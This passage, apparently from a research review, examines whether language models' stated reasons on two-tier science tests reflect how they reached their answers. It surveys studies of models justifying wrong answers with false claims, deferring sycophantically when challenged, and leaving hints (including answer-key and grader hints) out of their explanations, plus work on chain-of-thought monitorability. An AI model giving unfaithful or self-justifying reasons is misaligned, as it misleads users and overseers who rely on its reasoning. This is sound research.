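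Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a collection of about 290,000 questions about film stills, separates the difficulty of the reasons from the difficulty of the answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced it in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2019). Each question, such as why one person in a scene is pointing at another, comes with four possible answers and four possible reasons. The researchers report three scores:

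- how often the model picks the right answer
- how often it picks the right reason when told the correct answer
- how often it does both

Blind guessing gives 25% on each of the first two and 6.25% on the third. The model receives the correct answer before it chooses a reason, so its mistakes in the answer tier cannot affect the reason score.

The researchers also tried to keep the wording of the options from giving away the answers. They took each question's wrong options from the correct answers to other questions. Each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so a model gains little by learning what right answers tend to sound like.

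Their own model scored about 65% on answers, 67% on reasons and 44% on both. Multiplying the first two scores also gives 44%, the result expected if getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the reason right. So the model was hardly more likely to find the right reason for a question it had answered correctly than for one it had got wrong. The reasons were about as easy for it as the answers, but its score was still more than 20 points lower when both had to be right.

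On the static-fluid test, the same method would mean telling ChatGPT-4o that the object in item 6 floats and then asking for the reason. The correct answer may be a hint, since it narrows down which reasons make sense. A researcher can measure how much it helps by comparing the model's reason score when it is given the answer with its score when the reason tier is asked alone.

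## Does answering first change the reason a model then gives?

Telling a model the correct answer gives it a hint about the reason. On an ordinary two-tier test, the hint is the model's own first answer, which may be wrong and is already in the context when the model chooses a reason. Models learn from human writing, in which people who say that an object floats usually go on to explain why it floats. After a wrong answer, the most probable continuation may therefore be an argument for that answer, even if the model would explain the case correctly in a fresh conversation.

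Working that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer. If the model writes that the object in item 6 has lost material but kept its outer size, and then that its average density has fallen, both statements are in the context when it picks an option and make "float" more likely. But a model can settle on an option in its first line of working and spend the rest arguing for it.

### A wrong answer with a reason to match

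In item 10 of the static-fluid test, ChatGPT-4o answered that an object at rest in water was floating, but Werdhiana and colleagues regard it as suspended. Two options in the reason tier compare the object's mass with the water's, and three compare the densities. ChatGPT-4o chose the reason that fits its answer: the object is less dense than water.

Although ChatGPT-4o seems to be justifying its earlier answer, it may have chosen this reason because it misread the picture, which was still in its context. The researchers also asked it to choose the statement "consistent with the choice" in the first tier, which favours a reason that fits "floating" even if the model has detected its mistake.

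To separate these explanations, a researcher can show the picture in a new chat and ask only how the object's density compares with the water's. If ChatGPT-4o still answers "less than", the misreading is enough to explain the pair of responses. If it answers "equal to", its first answer or the wording of the second question must have changed its choice.

Earlier statements in a conversation can override what an image shows. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tested this with conversations about images in which the third question assumes something the image does not show, and later questions ask the model to explain or compare it. Models tended to stay consistent with the false assumption instead of checking the image, and their explanations could follow logically from it. This is only roughly comparable to item 10, where the false statement came from the model rather than the user.

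### The snowballing experiment

An early experiment on this problem is Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wanted to know whether a model that has given a wrong answer will support it with claims that it can recognise as false. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks and gave them to ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4:

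- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether a US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights (it was never possible)

These questions are hard to answer immediately because a model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, and checking a large number for factors or following a chain of flights takes several steps. But GPT-4 began its reply with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 also tended to do this when answering yes-or-no questions about cells in the 2024 three-tier study.

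Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (13 × 745 is 9,685.) The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim from each justification in a new session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. If the model now rejected the claim, they called the claim a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false statement that resulted from an earlier one.

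| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but its counts, 98 out of 153, come to 64%.) Making the models' word choices more random hardly changed the results.

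A model that tends to say "no" could produce some of these figures without recognising its mistakes, because on the prime numbers "no" is both the wrong first answer and the right reply to the later check. This tendency can't explain all the results, because on the other two tasks the models first said "yes" and then rejected their own evidence.

All the numbers in the experiment were prime, so any factors that a model offered after saying "no" had to be wrong. The experiment shows that the models often knew enough to reject their justifications. It does not measure how much the first answer changed those justifications, because the researchers never supplied a different first answer and compared the results.

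Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models work through the problem before answering. The average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Earlier mistakes still caused later ones. ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its route. GPT-4 made only 58 errors on the 1,500 questions, but 55 of them involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

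### Commitment inside the working

Models that write hidden reasoning before they reply can still commit themselves early in that reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes steps in which a model states something false but gets the same fact right without the preceding steps. The study found these errors to be very common among the false statements in models' reasoning.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found cases where longer reasoning entrenched a wrong guess, as the model recalled or invented details that supported it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Because these percentages depend on the length of the reasoning, the wrong answer appeared after more words at high effort if that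 reasoning was more than 2.7 times as long. The model also repeated the wrong answer more often at high effort, frequently with invented details.

*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. The researchers traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. This belief usually formed in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning was built on it. In one puzzle, a model worked out where a falling block would land and stated this as its conclusion, but then submitted the square it had chosen at the start. Because the analysis starts from failures, it gives little idea of how often models notice a wrong belief in time.

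It is unclear whether larger models do better. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that when errors in a model's own text lead to further errors, they accumulate faster in larger models. It attributes this to the way a model conditions on its own earlier words, not to its training. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models false premises and found that larger models corrected them more often, although corrections were fairly rare. Both findings can be true, since correcting someone else's premise is a different task from catching an error in one's own text.

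*PHRBench* distinguishes models that accept a false premise, work around it or correct it. On most two-tier tests, a model cannot correct a wrong first answer when it gives its reason, because the list of reasons does not include "my first answer was wrong". It could do so in a written explanation.

### How firmly does a model hold to its choice?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured what happens when a model can see its earlier answer. They asked models for the latitude of a city, with two numbers to choose from. In a second message, they either left the model's answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and invited the model to change it. They also said that another model, with a stated accuracy, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they hid its answer. (There was no other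 model, so the researchers could choose the advice freely.)

When GPT-4o received no useful advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time if that answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it raised the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options.

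When the answer was hidden, advice to choose the other option usually changed it in all four models below. When the answer was visible, the same advice still changed GPT-4o's answer most of the time, but it changed the other models' answers much less often:

| Model | Changed its answer after opposing advice: answer hidden | Changed its answer after opposing advice: answer visible |
|---|---|---|
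| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |

The Gemma models are Google's, and o1-preview was an early OpenAI model that reasoned before it replied. Like the others, o1-preview was more likely to keep an answer when it could see it, so hidden reasoning does not by itself prevent the effect.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the cause, using Gemma 3 12B. To test whether the model simply copied its earlier answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. If it were just copying, it should have kept the wrong answer, but it changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer. To test whether the model favoured what it could read over what it had to recall, they also invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the context. The effect was about as strong as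 before.

Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed 33% of its answers when the earlier answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. This complicates the simple account of the mechanism, because the visible answer was in the context in both this version and the original one. It seems to matter whether the model treats the answer as its own.

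Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the strength of the effect also depends a great deal on how researchers write the prompt and which parts of the conversation they keep, and that the effect may be weaker in larger models.

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely abandons a visible answer without prompting. This makes it plausible that its reasons would support that answer, but they did not ask for reasons, so their results don't show that it would pick a false one to do so.

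### How can a right reason follow a wrong answer?

ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4 often gave the right reason after a wrong answer, although wrong answers should tend to be followed by wrong reasons if models give reasons that support their answers.

One explanation is that a true reason can support a wrong answer. ChatGPT-4o answered "almost float" in item 6, and only two of the reason options would explain the object rising: its density decreases, or its weight decreases. The first is the keyed reason, so a model could defend the wrong answer and still earn the mark on the reason tier. This could not happen with Zhang and colleagues' prime numbers, because no true factorisation could support the wrong answer.

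An answer may also contain too little information to influence the reason. In many of GPT-4's false negatives on the Force Concept Inventory, the answer was the letter of a path in a drawing. If the model does not connect the letter with the right path, the letter does not commit it to any claim about physics, and it can explain the motion as though it had not yet answered. That would account for GPT-4's 40 false negatives on the item with the swinging ball.

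Answering first may also have little effect when a model can reliably identify the correct reason. Gemma usually rejected the wrong answer to a very easy question about even numbers. In the latitude experiment, it was more likely to change answers it had given with less confidence. Answering first should therefore matter most when the model has low confidence in the reason.

ChatGPT-4o's scores suggest that its reasons did not depend heavily on its answers, at least on the six items where it picked the correct reason 85% of the time or more. For example, if it answered one of these items correctly in 30 of 100 runs and picked the correct reason in 85, at least 55 of those correct reasons must have followed wrong answers. It would then have picked the correct reason after at least 55 of its 70 wrong answers, or about 79%.

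This doesn't show whether the model ignored those wrong answers or found them compatible with the correct reason, but the individual pairs would. "Almost float" with "the density decreases" is consistent with commitment, while "sink" with the same reason counts against it. A researcher with the 61 pairs for each item can count the false negatives of each kind.

### What the follow-up dialogues show

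After the test, Werdhiana and colleagues argued with ChatGPT-4o about some of its choices. They report that it tended to keep defending wrong choices, even with contradictory arguments, but conceded when they pointed out its errors. They also found that it agreed with statements containing mistakes they had planted. The interpretation of each dialogue therefore depends on how much the researcher revealed.

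In the dialogue about item 6, ChatGPT-4o first explained that the hollow increases the object's volume while its mass stays the same. The researcher remarked only that it seemed to be using the density formula without considering the specific case. ChatGPT-4o then correctly explained that removing material reduces the mass but leaves the outer volume unchanged. The researcher had not told it this, so it could evidently produce the correct physics. As with the false factors, the first explanation was not simply due to a gap in knowledge, although this check took place in the same chat and came with a hint.

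The planted error, about filling a hollow object with air, is harder to interpret. ChatGPT-4o had already been arguing the same thing, so it might have agreed because it was sticking to its own argument or because it was deferring to the researcher. The claim may also have been correct, depending on what was in the hollow before. An error that contradicted something the model had said would be a better test, because a model that agreed with it would be deferring, while one that objected would be holding to its answer or to the facts.

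On item 8, ChatGPT-4o changed both its answer and its reason after the researcher asked whether it wanted to change them and what its final decision was. The new reason supports the new answer, but that is weak evidence of understanding. The researcher's question had signalled that the first answer-reason pair was wrong, and the model again wrote its reason after its answer.

A challenge can also lead a model to withdraw its answer without giving a new one. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş asked ChatGPT-3.5 what happens to the ice on a frozen lake after it absorbs heat from the morning sun. The expected answer was that its internal energy increases. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that the mass of the ice would decrease, and defended this answer. When the researchers presented evidence that nothing would make the mass decrease, it replied that it could not make a definitive statement.

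### Correction or deference?

A challenge is some evidence of a mistake, but how far should it move a model? If c is the model's confidence in its answer to a two-option question, and a is the accuracy of an adviser who prefers the other option, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

new confidence = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when they hid GPT-4o's earlier answer from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.44 times as far as it should have, on average. A shift that large would lower the confidence in this example to 39% and change the model's answer.

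Some of the advice came from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two options. Gemma 3 12B still switched more than half the time after this advice, unless its confidence in its hidden answer was above about 77%.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. Kumaran and colleagues mention this training as a possible cause because earlier research had linked it to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They don't think sycophancy is the whole explanation, because advice that agreed with the models influenced them only slightly more than it should have. The advice in their experiment also came from another model, whereas ChatGPT-4o was answering the person who had set the questions.

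Newer models still change their answers when challenged. In a 2026 comparison of seven frontier models on 57 exam subjects, the rate of changed answers ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%, and the stability of a model's answers could not be judged from its accuracy alone. Research from 2024 found that models' second answers were often less accurate overall than their first.

To tell whether a model is correcting its mistakes or deferring to the user, a researcher has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones, in the same words. A model that drops 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones is correcting mistakes, while one that drops 60% of both is deferring. Werdhiana and colleagues print only dialogues about choices they had marked wrong or explanations they thought faulty, so the dialogues cannot show whether ChatGPT-4o was correcting mistakes or deferring.

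### An experiment to isolate the effect

To find out whether the first answer changes the reason, a researcher has to control that answer. With a programming interface, the researcher can write the model's side of the first exchange and then send the reason tier as usual. Item 6 would need these versions, each in a fresh conversation:

1. The model sees the situation and the reason tier, with no first answer.
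2. The model answers the first tier itself.
3. The researcher inserts "float", the right answer, as the model's reply.
4. The researcher inserts "sink", a wrong answer, as the model's reply.
5. The researcher writes in the user's message that another student answered "sink".

"Sink" is a better choice than "almost float" because the reason that fully supports it, that the object's volume decreases, is false. To choose a reason that supports "sink", a model therefore has to reject the correct one. The researcher should also change the option about weight, since making a hollow does reduce the weight and the list would otherwise contain two true statements.

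The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. "More common" means more common than in the version with no first answer.

| Hypothesis | Model's own answer | "Sink" inserted as the model's answer | "Sink" credited to another student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model defends its own answer | The reason tends to fit | "Volume decreases" is more common | Little change |
| Any answer in the context acts as a hint | The reason tends to fit | "Volume decreases" is more common | "Volume decreases" is more common |
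| One mistake, such as a misread picture, causes both choices | The reason tends to fit | No change | No change |
| The model chooses the reason independently | The reason fits no more often than chance | No change | No change |

All but the last hypothesis predict the same result when the model gives its own answer, so an ordinary two-tier test cannot distinguish them. More than one may be true of the same model, in which case the changes will be partial.

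The researcher also needs to compare wordings of the reason tier, and can do this by running every version twice, once asking for the statement that matches the first answer and once asking for the statement that is true whatever the first answer was. If "volume decreases" becomes more common only when the model is asked for a matching statement, the model is following that instruction.

If a model uses hidden reasoning, the software should drop the earlier reasoning in every version, because an answer the researcher inserted has no reasoning behind it. Otherwise the model can draw on its own working in version 2 but not in versions 3 and 4. It is also worth repeating the experiment at a higher reasoning effort, to see whether more working before the reason weakens the effect of the inserted answer or helps the model defend it.

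The researcher can then reverse the tiers, asking for the reason first and the answer second. If an early answer distorts the reason, the reason score should rise when the reason comes first. If choosing a reason first helps the model find the answer, the answer score should rise too. But in this order the model sees the list of reasons before it answers, which may contain clues to the answer. A control version should show the list first without asking the model to choose a reason.

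Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt was a reversal of this kind, but it both kept the models from committing to an answer in the first word and let them work through the problem before answering. To separate these two effects, a researcher can have the model copy out the question before it answers, which delays the answer without adding any reasoning steps.

With 60 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 50% is about 9 percentage points, so a single item will reveal only effects of roughly 20 points or more. Running all 25 items reduces the standard error of the average difference to about 2 points. For each item, the researcher would first need to find a wrong answer whose supporting reason is false, and some items may not have one.

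## Does a matching reason show what produced the answer?

A correct answer with a matching reason does not show that a language model used that reason to reach the answer. Suppose a model marks the magnesium oxide item "true" and then picks the reason about strong ionic forces. Both choices are correct, and the reason supports the answer. The model could have worked the answer out from the forces in the solid, but it could also have made the same choices if the item was in its training data, or if it tends to choose "true" when a statement sounds like a textbook. In those last two cases, it would only have had to recognise the correct explanation in the list, and the reason would be a post-hoc justification.

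A matching reason is weaker evidence of what produced the answer if the respondent would probably have picked it anyway. Suppose a teacher thinks a student's correct answer is equally likely to have come from the correct reason or from somewhere else. A student who used the correct reason will pick it, and one who didn't and guesses among four reasons will pick it a quarter of the time. Seeing the student pick it should therefore raise the teacher's confidence that it produced the answer from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. A model that has learned to recognise good explanations from a great deal of chemistry writing might pick the right reason 90% of the time even when its answer came from somewhere else. The same calculation then gives only 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

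### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

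Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to use human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also advise against using answer keys, since an explanation should be faithful whether the output is right or wrong. Both points apply to two-tier tests, because the paired score depends on an answer key and the coherence score depends on a physicist's view of which reasons support which answers. Neither score compares the stated reason with the process inside the model that produced the answer.

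An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because the highlights help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, although the highlighted parts had nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs. Similarly, a good reason on a two-tier test may indicate that the answer is right even if the reason didn't produce the answer.

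They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where it doesn't match that process. They would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a model's explanations are on a particular task or kind of question.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes. In a hint experiment, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

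Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For instance, they suggested an answer to the models or showed them worked examples in which the answer was always A. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations gave other reasons. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models that reason at length before replying. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

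Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run, the newest of them from early 2026. He used 498 questions with four options each and six kinds of hint. He counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option, and then measured how many of these switches came with working that acknowledged the hint:

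acknowledgement rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted option

The rate was 70% overall, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, while the kind of hint and the method of judging the working mattered more. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the working depended on the hint. His second method first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

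| What the hint says | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
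| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The gap in the second row probably arises because a model's working can mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts any mention, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 checked for reliance on the hint. Young got a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

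The first row is the closest to a two-tier test, where the model's earlier answer is in the context when it gives its reason. It has the lowest acknowledgment rate by Claude Sonnet 4's count, but some of its switches may be due to chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model that wavers between options could switch to the hinted one without being influenced by the hint, and would then have no influence to acknowledge. With a sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, there were 186 switches. If 186 of the first row's switches were due to chance, and none of those counted as acknowledged, the rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 36%.

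Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final replies, using keywords alone. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of cases and in their replies in about 29%. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can run, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the reason given on a two-tier test is part of the reply, so it may omit a hint that the model's hidden reasoning discussed openly.

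A hint test can use only the cases where the hint changes the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers despite misleading cues in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Newer models may switch even less often. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong post on hint-based faithfulness tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than its predecessors, which made the company's existing tests less informative.

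On two-tier tests, hints that point to the right answer matter more than hints that point to a wrong one, because they can lead a model to give both the correct answer and the correct reason. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 95% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds for school science, a model is least likely to mention an influence when it leads to a correct answer.

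### Is leaving out a hint the same as giving a false reason?

A stated reason can be true but incomplete. Suppose a model says that a hollowed-out object floats because its density has fallen, but doesn't mention that a professor's opinion also influenced its answer. The density may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify such incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

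The researchers first repeated the usual experiment with three small models. In at least 80% of the replies that switched to the hinted answer, the working did not mention the hint. They then generated 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that, among k replies that switched to the hinted answer, at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. The chance hardly rose when the hint was in tags or marked the answer with black squares. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

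But a figure of 90% over 16 attempts is possible even when each reply is unlikely to mention the hint. If each reply independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who read a single reply would still miss the hint's influence 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that their measure could be picking out a few replies that mention the hint by chance, and they rely on a second experiment to address this.

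In that experiment they split the hint's effect into two parts. Call the question without the hint x, the question with the hint x_h, the working written without the hint c, and the working written with it c_h. Then p(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and working c:

- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- effect through the working = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

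For the second line, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the working it led to, using only working that does not mention the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the working must have carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions. The working therefore affected the answer, but it does not fully explain it, because it gives the argument that influenced the model without mentioning that the professor's opinion shaped that argument.

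The paper used a language model to judge whether working mentioned the hint, and it was unreliable at detecting mentions. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The conclusions held when Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparison with other faithfulness tests, using only working that contained none of the hint's words.

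Zaman and Srivastava's title responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret models, and disputed that assumption. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

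### Cutting and corrupting the working

Another way to find out whether written working matters is to change it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model from Anthropic answer questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of working for each question. They then intervened in four ways:

- They cut the working off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
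- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the working with dots, to see whether the extra length alone improved the answers.
- They had a model reword the working, to see whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. It was evidently using its written working to reach its answer, because when the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in that working, the model continued from the false figure and got 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%.

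On two sets of school science questions and a third on elementary science, the model's complete working changed its final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems. Working also helped most on the algebra problems, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easier set of school science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without working. Dots did not improve the answers, and rewording the working made little difference.

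Working also changed the answers of a smaller model (13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) more often than those of the largest one (175 billion) on seven of the eight tests. A model that can answer a question immediately relies little on its working. Most two-tier items come from school science, so strong models may well answer them with little reliance on their working, as the largest model did with the easy science questions.

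Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning that comes too late to affect the answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful. For example, someone who answers from memory may then correctly explain how they learned the fact, even though the explanation played no part in producing the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness occur under different conditions. Answers that stayed the same with or without reasoning came mostly from questions on which the model had a strong prior belief, while unfaithfulness alone was more likely where its belief was weak.

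In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer before the model wrote any working. They then shifted the activity along the direction the probe had found. This changed the answer far more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions, so the probe's direction influences the answer. In such cases the model writes the working after the decision, even though the reader sees the working before the answer.

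### Contradictions without a hint

Hints are artificial, and a model that fails to mention one might behave better on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues therefore tested models on pairs of plain questions with opposite answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, and collected ten answers to each question, each with its working shown.

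Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the published example, its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. The correct answer to the reverse question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the model was not applying the same rule to both questions.

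A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the less accurate answers went in the direction of that lean. The unfaithful share was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two of 4,834 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning. Claude's rate rose slightly with a longer allowance because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to answer.

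Another possible explanation the researchers offer is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and different facts lead honestly to different answers. They think this is unlikely to explain everything, partly because the answer a model leaned toward could be detected to some extent in its internal activity before it began to reason. The low rates for the better models are reassuring, but the method finds only biases strong enough to produce contradictory answers, so a model that answers both questions correctly for reasons it doesn't state will pass.

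*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also works without planted hints. It tests models' explanations with counterfactual experiments, which change something about the situation and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. It found some stated reasoning that named the wrong cause, and some that left out important parts of the decision, so that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

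### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, think that tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful do not show what produced its answers. Most of these tests change the model's input or its written reasoning and compare the outputs. They argue that this shows only whether the outputs are consistent with one another, and that a model could be perfectly consistent while using separate internal processes to choose an answer and to explain it.

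To support the argument, the researchers ran eight existing tests on 11 models, using 100 questions from each of five tasks. If the tests measured one property, they should roughly agree. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B was faithful in 65% of cases according to one test and 1% according to another. GPT-2, an early, weak model, got 100% on the hint test and 0% when the researchers cut its working short. Both scores arise because GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input. Hints don't change its answers, which counts as faithful on the first test, and cutting its working short doesn't change them either, which counts as unfaithful on the second.

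Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. A score near 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the same words in similar proportions. Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either, only that it comes a step closer to the model's inner workings.

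The objection is stronger against good results than against bad ones. If a hint reliably changes a model's answer and the explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has omitted a cause, and a researcher can establish that without looking inside the model. A pass means only that one test did not detect a problem. Lanham and colleagues take this view of their own experiments, each of which aims to rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise call what they measure behavioural faithfulness and treat it as necessary but not sufficient.

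*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes a more ambitious reply by proposing a different standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related questions. The observer makes one prediction from the answer alone and another from the answer with its explanation, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation reveals. In the item about the hollowed-out object, a model that explains its answer by a fall in density should also say that refilling the hollow with the removed material would leave the object suspended. But an observer who knows physics can already predict a competent model's answers, so the explanation can add more when the model is wrong.

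Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about testing explanations for faithfulness, describes it as an open validation problem because tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### When the model needs its working

The case for trusting a model's working is stronger when the model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. Some clues were simple enough to use at once, while others needed working. When a model needed working to use a clue, the working almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that use, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

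METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper writes down the intermediate results because they need them. The page won't show why they chose that method, but changing a digit in those results will change the answer.

On the motion inventory, switching on GPT-5.2's reasoning corrected most of its errors on the orbital-motion item, so the reasoning must have contributed something. If a model always gets an item right without reasoning, its score can't show whether its working is a faithful account of how it reached the answer or an afterthought. Researchers who want working that affects the answer should therefore choose items that take several steps and check that accuracy falls when the model answers without reasoning.

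### What each kind of pair supports

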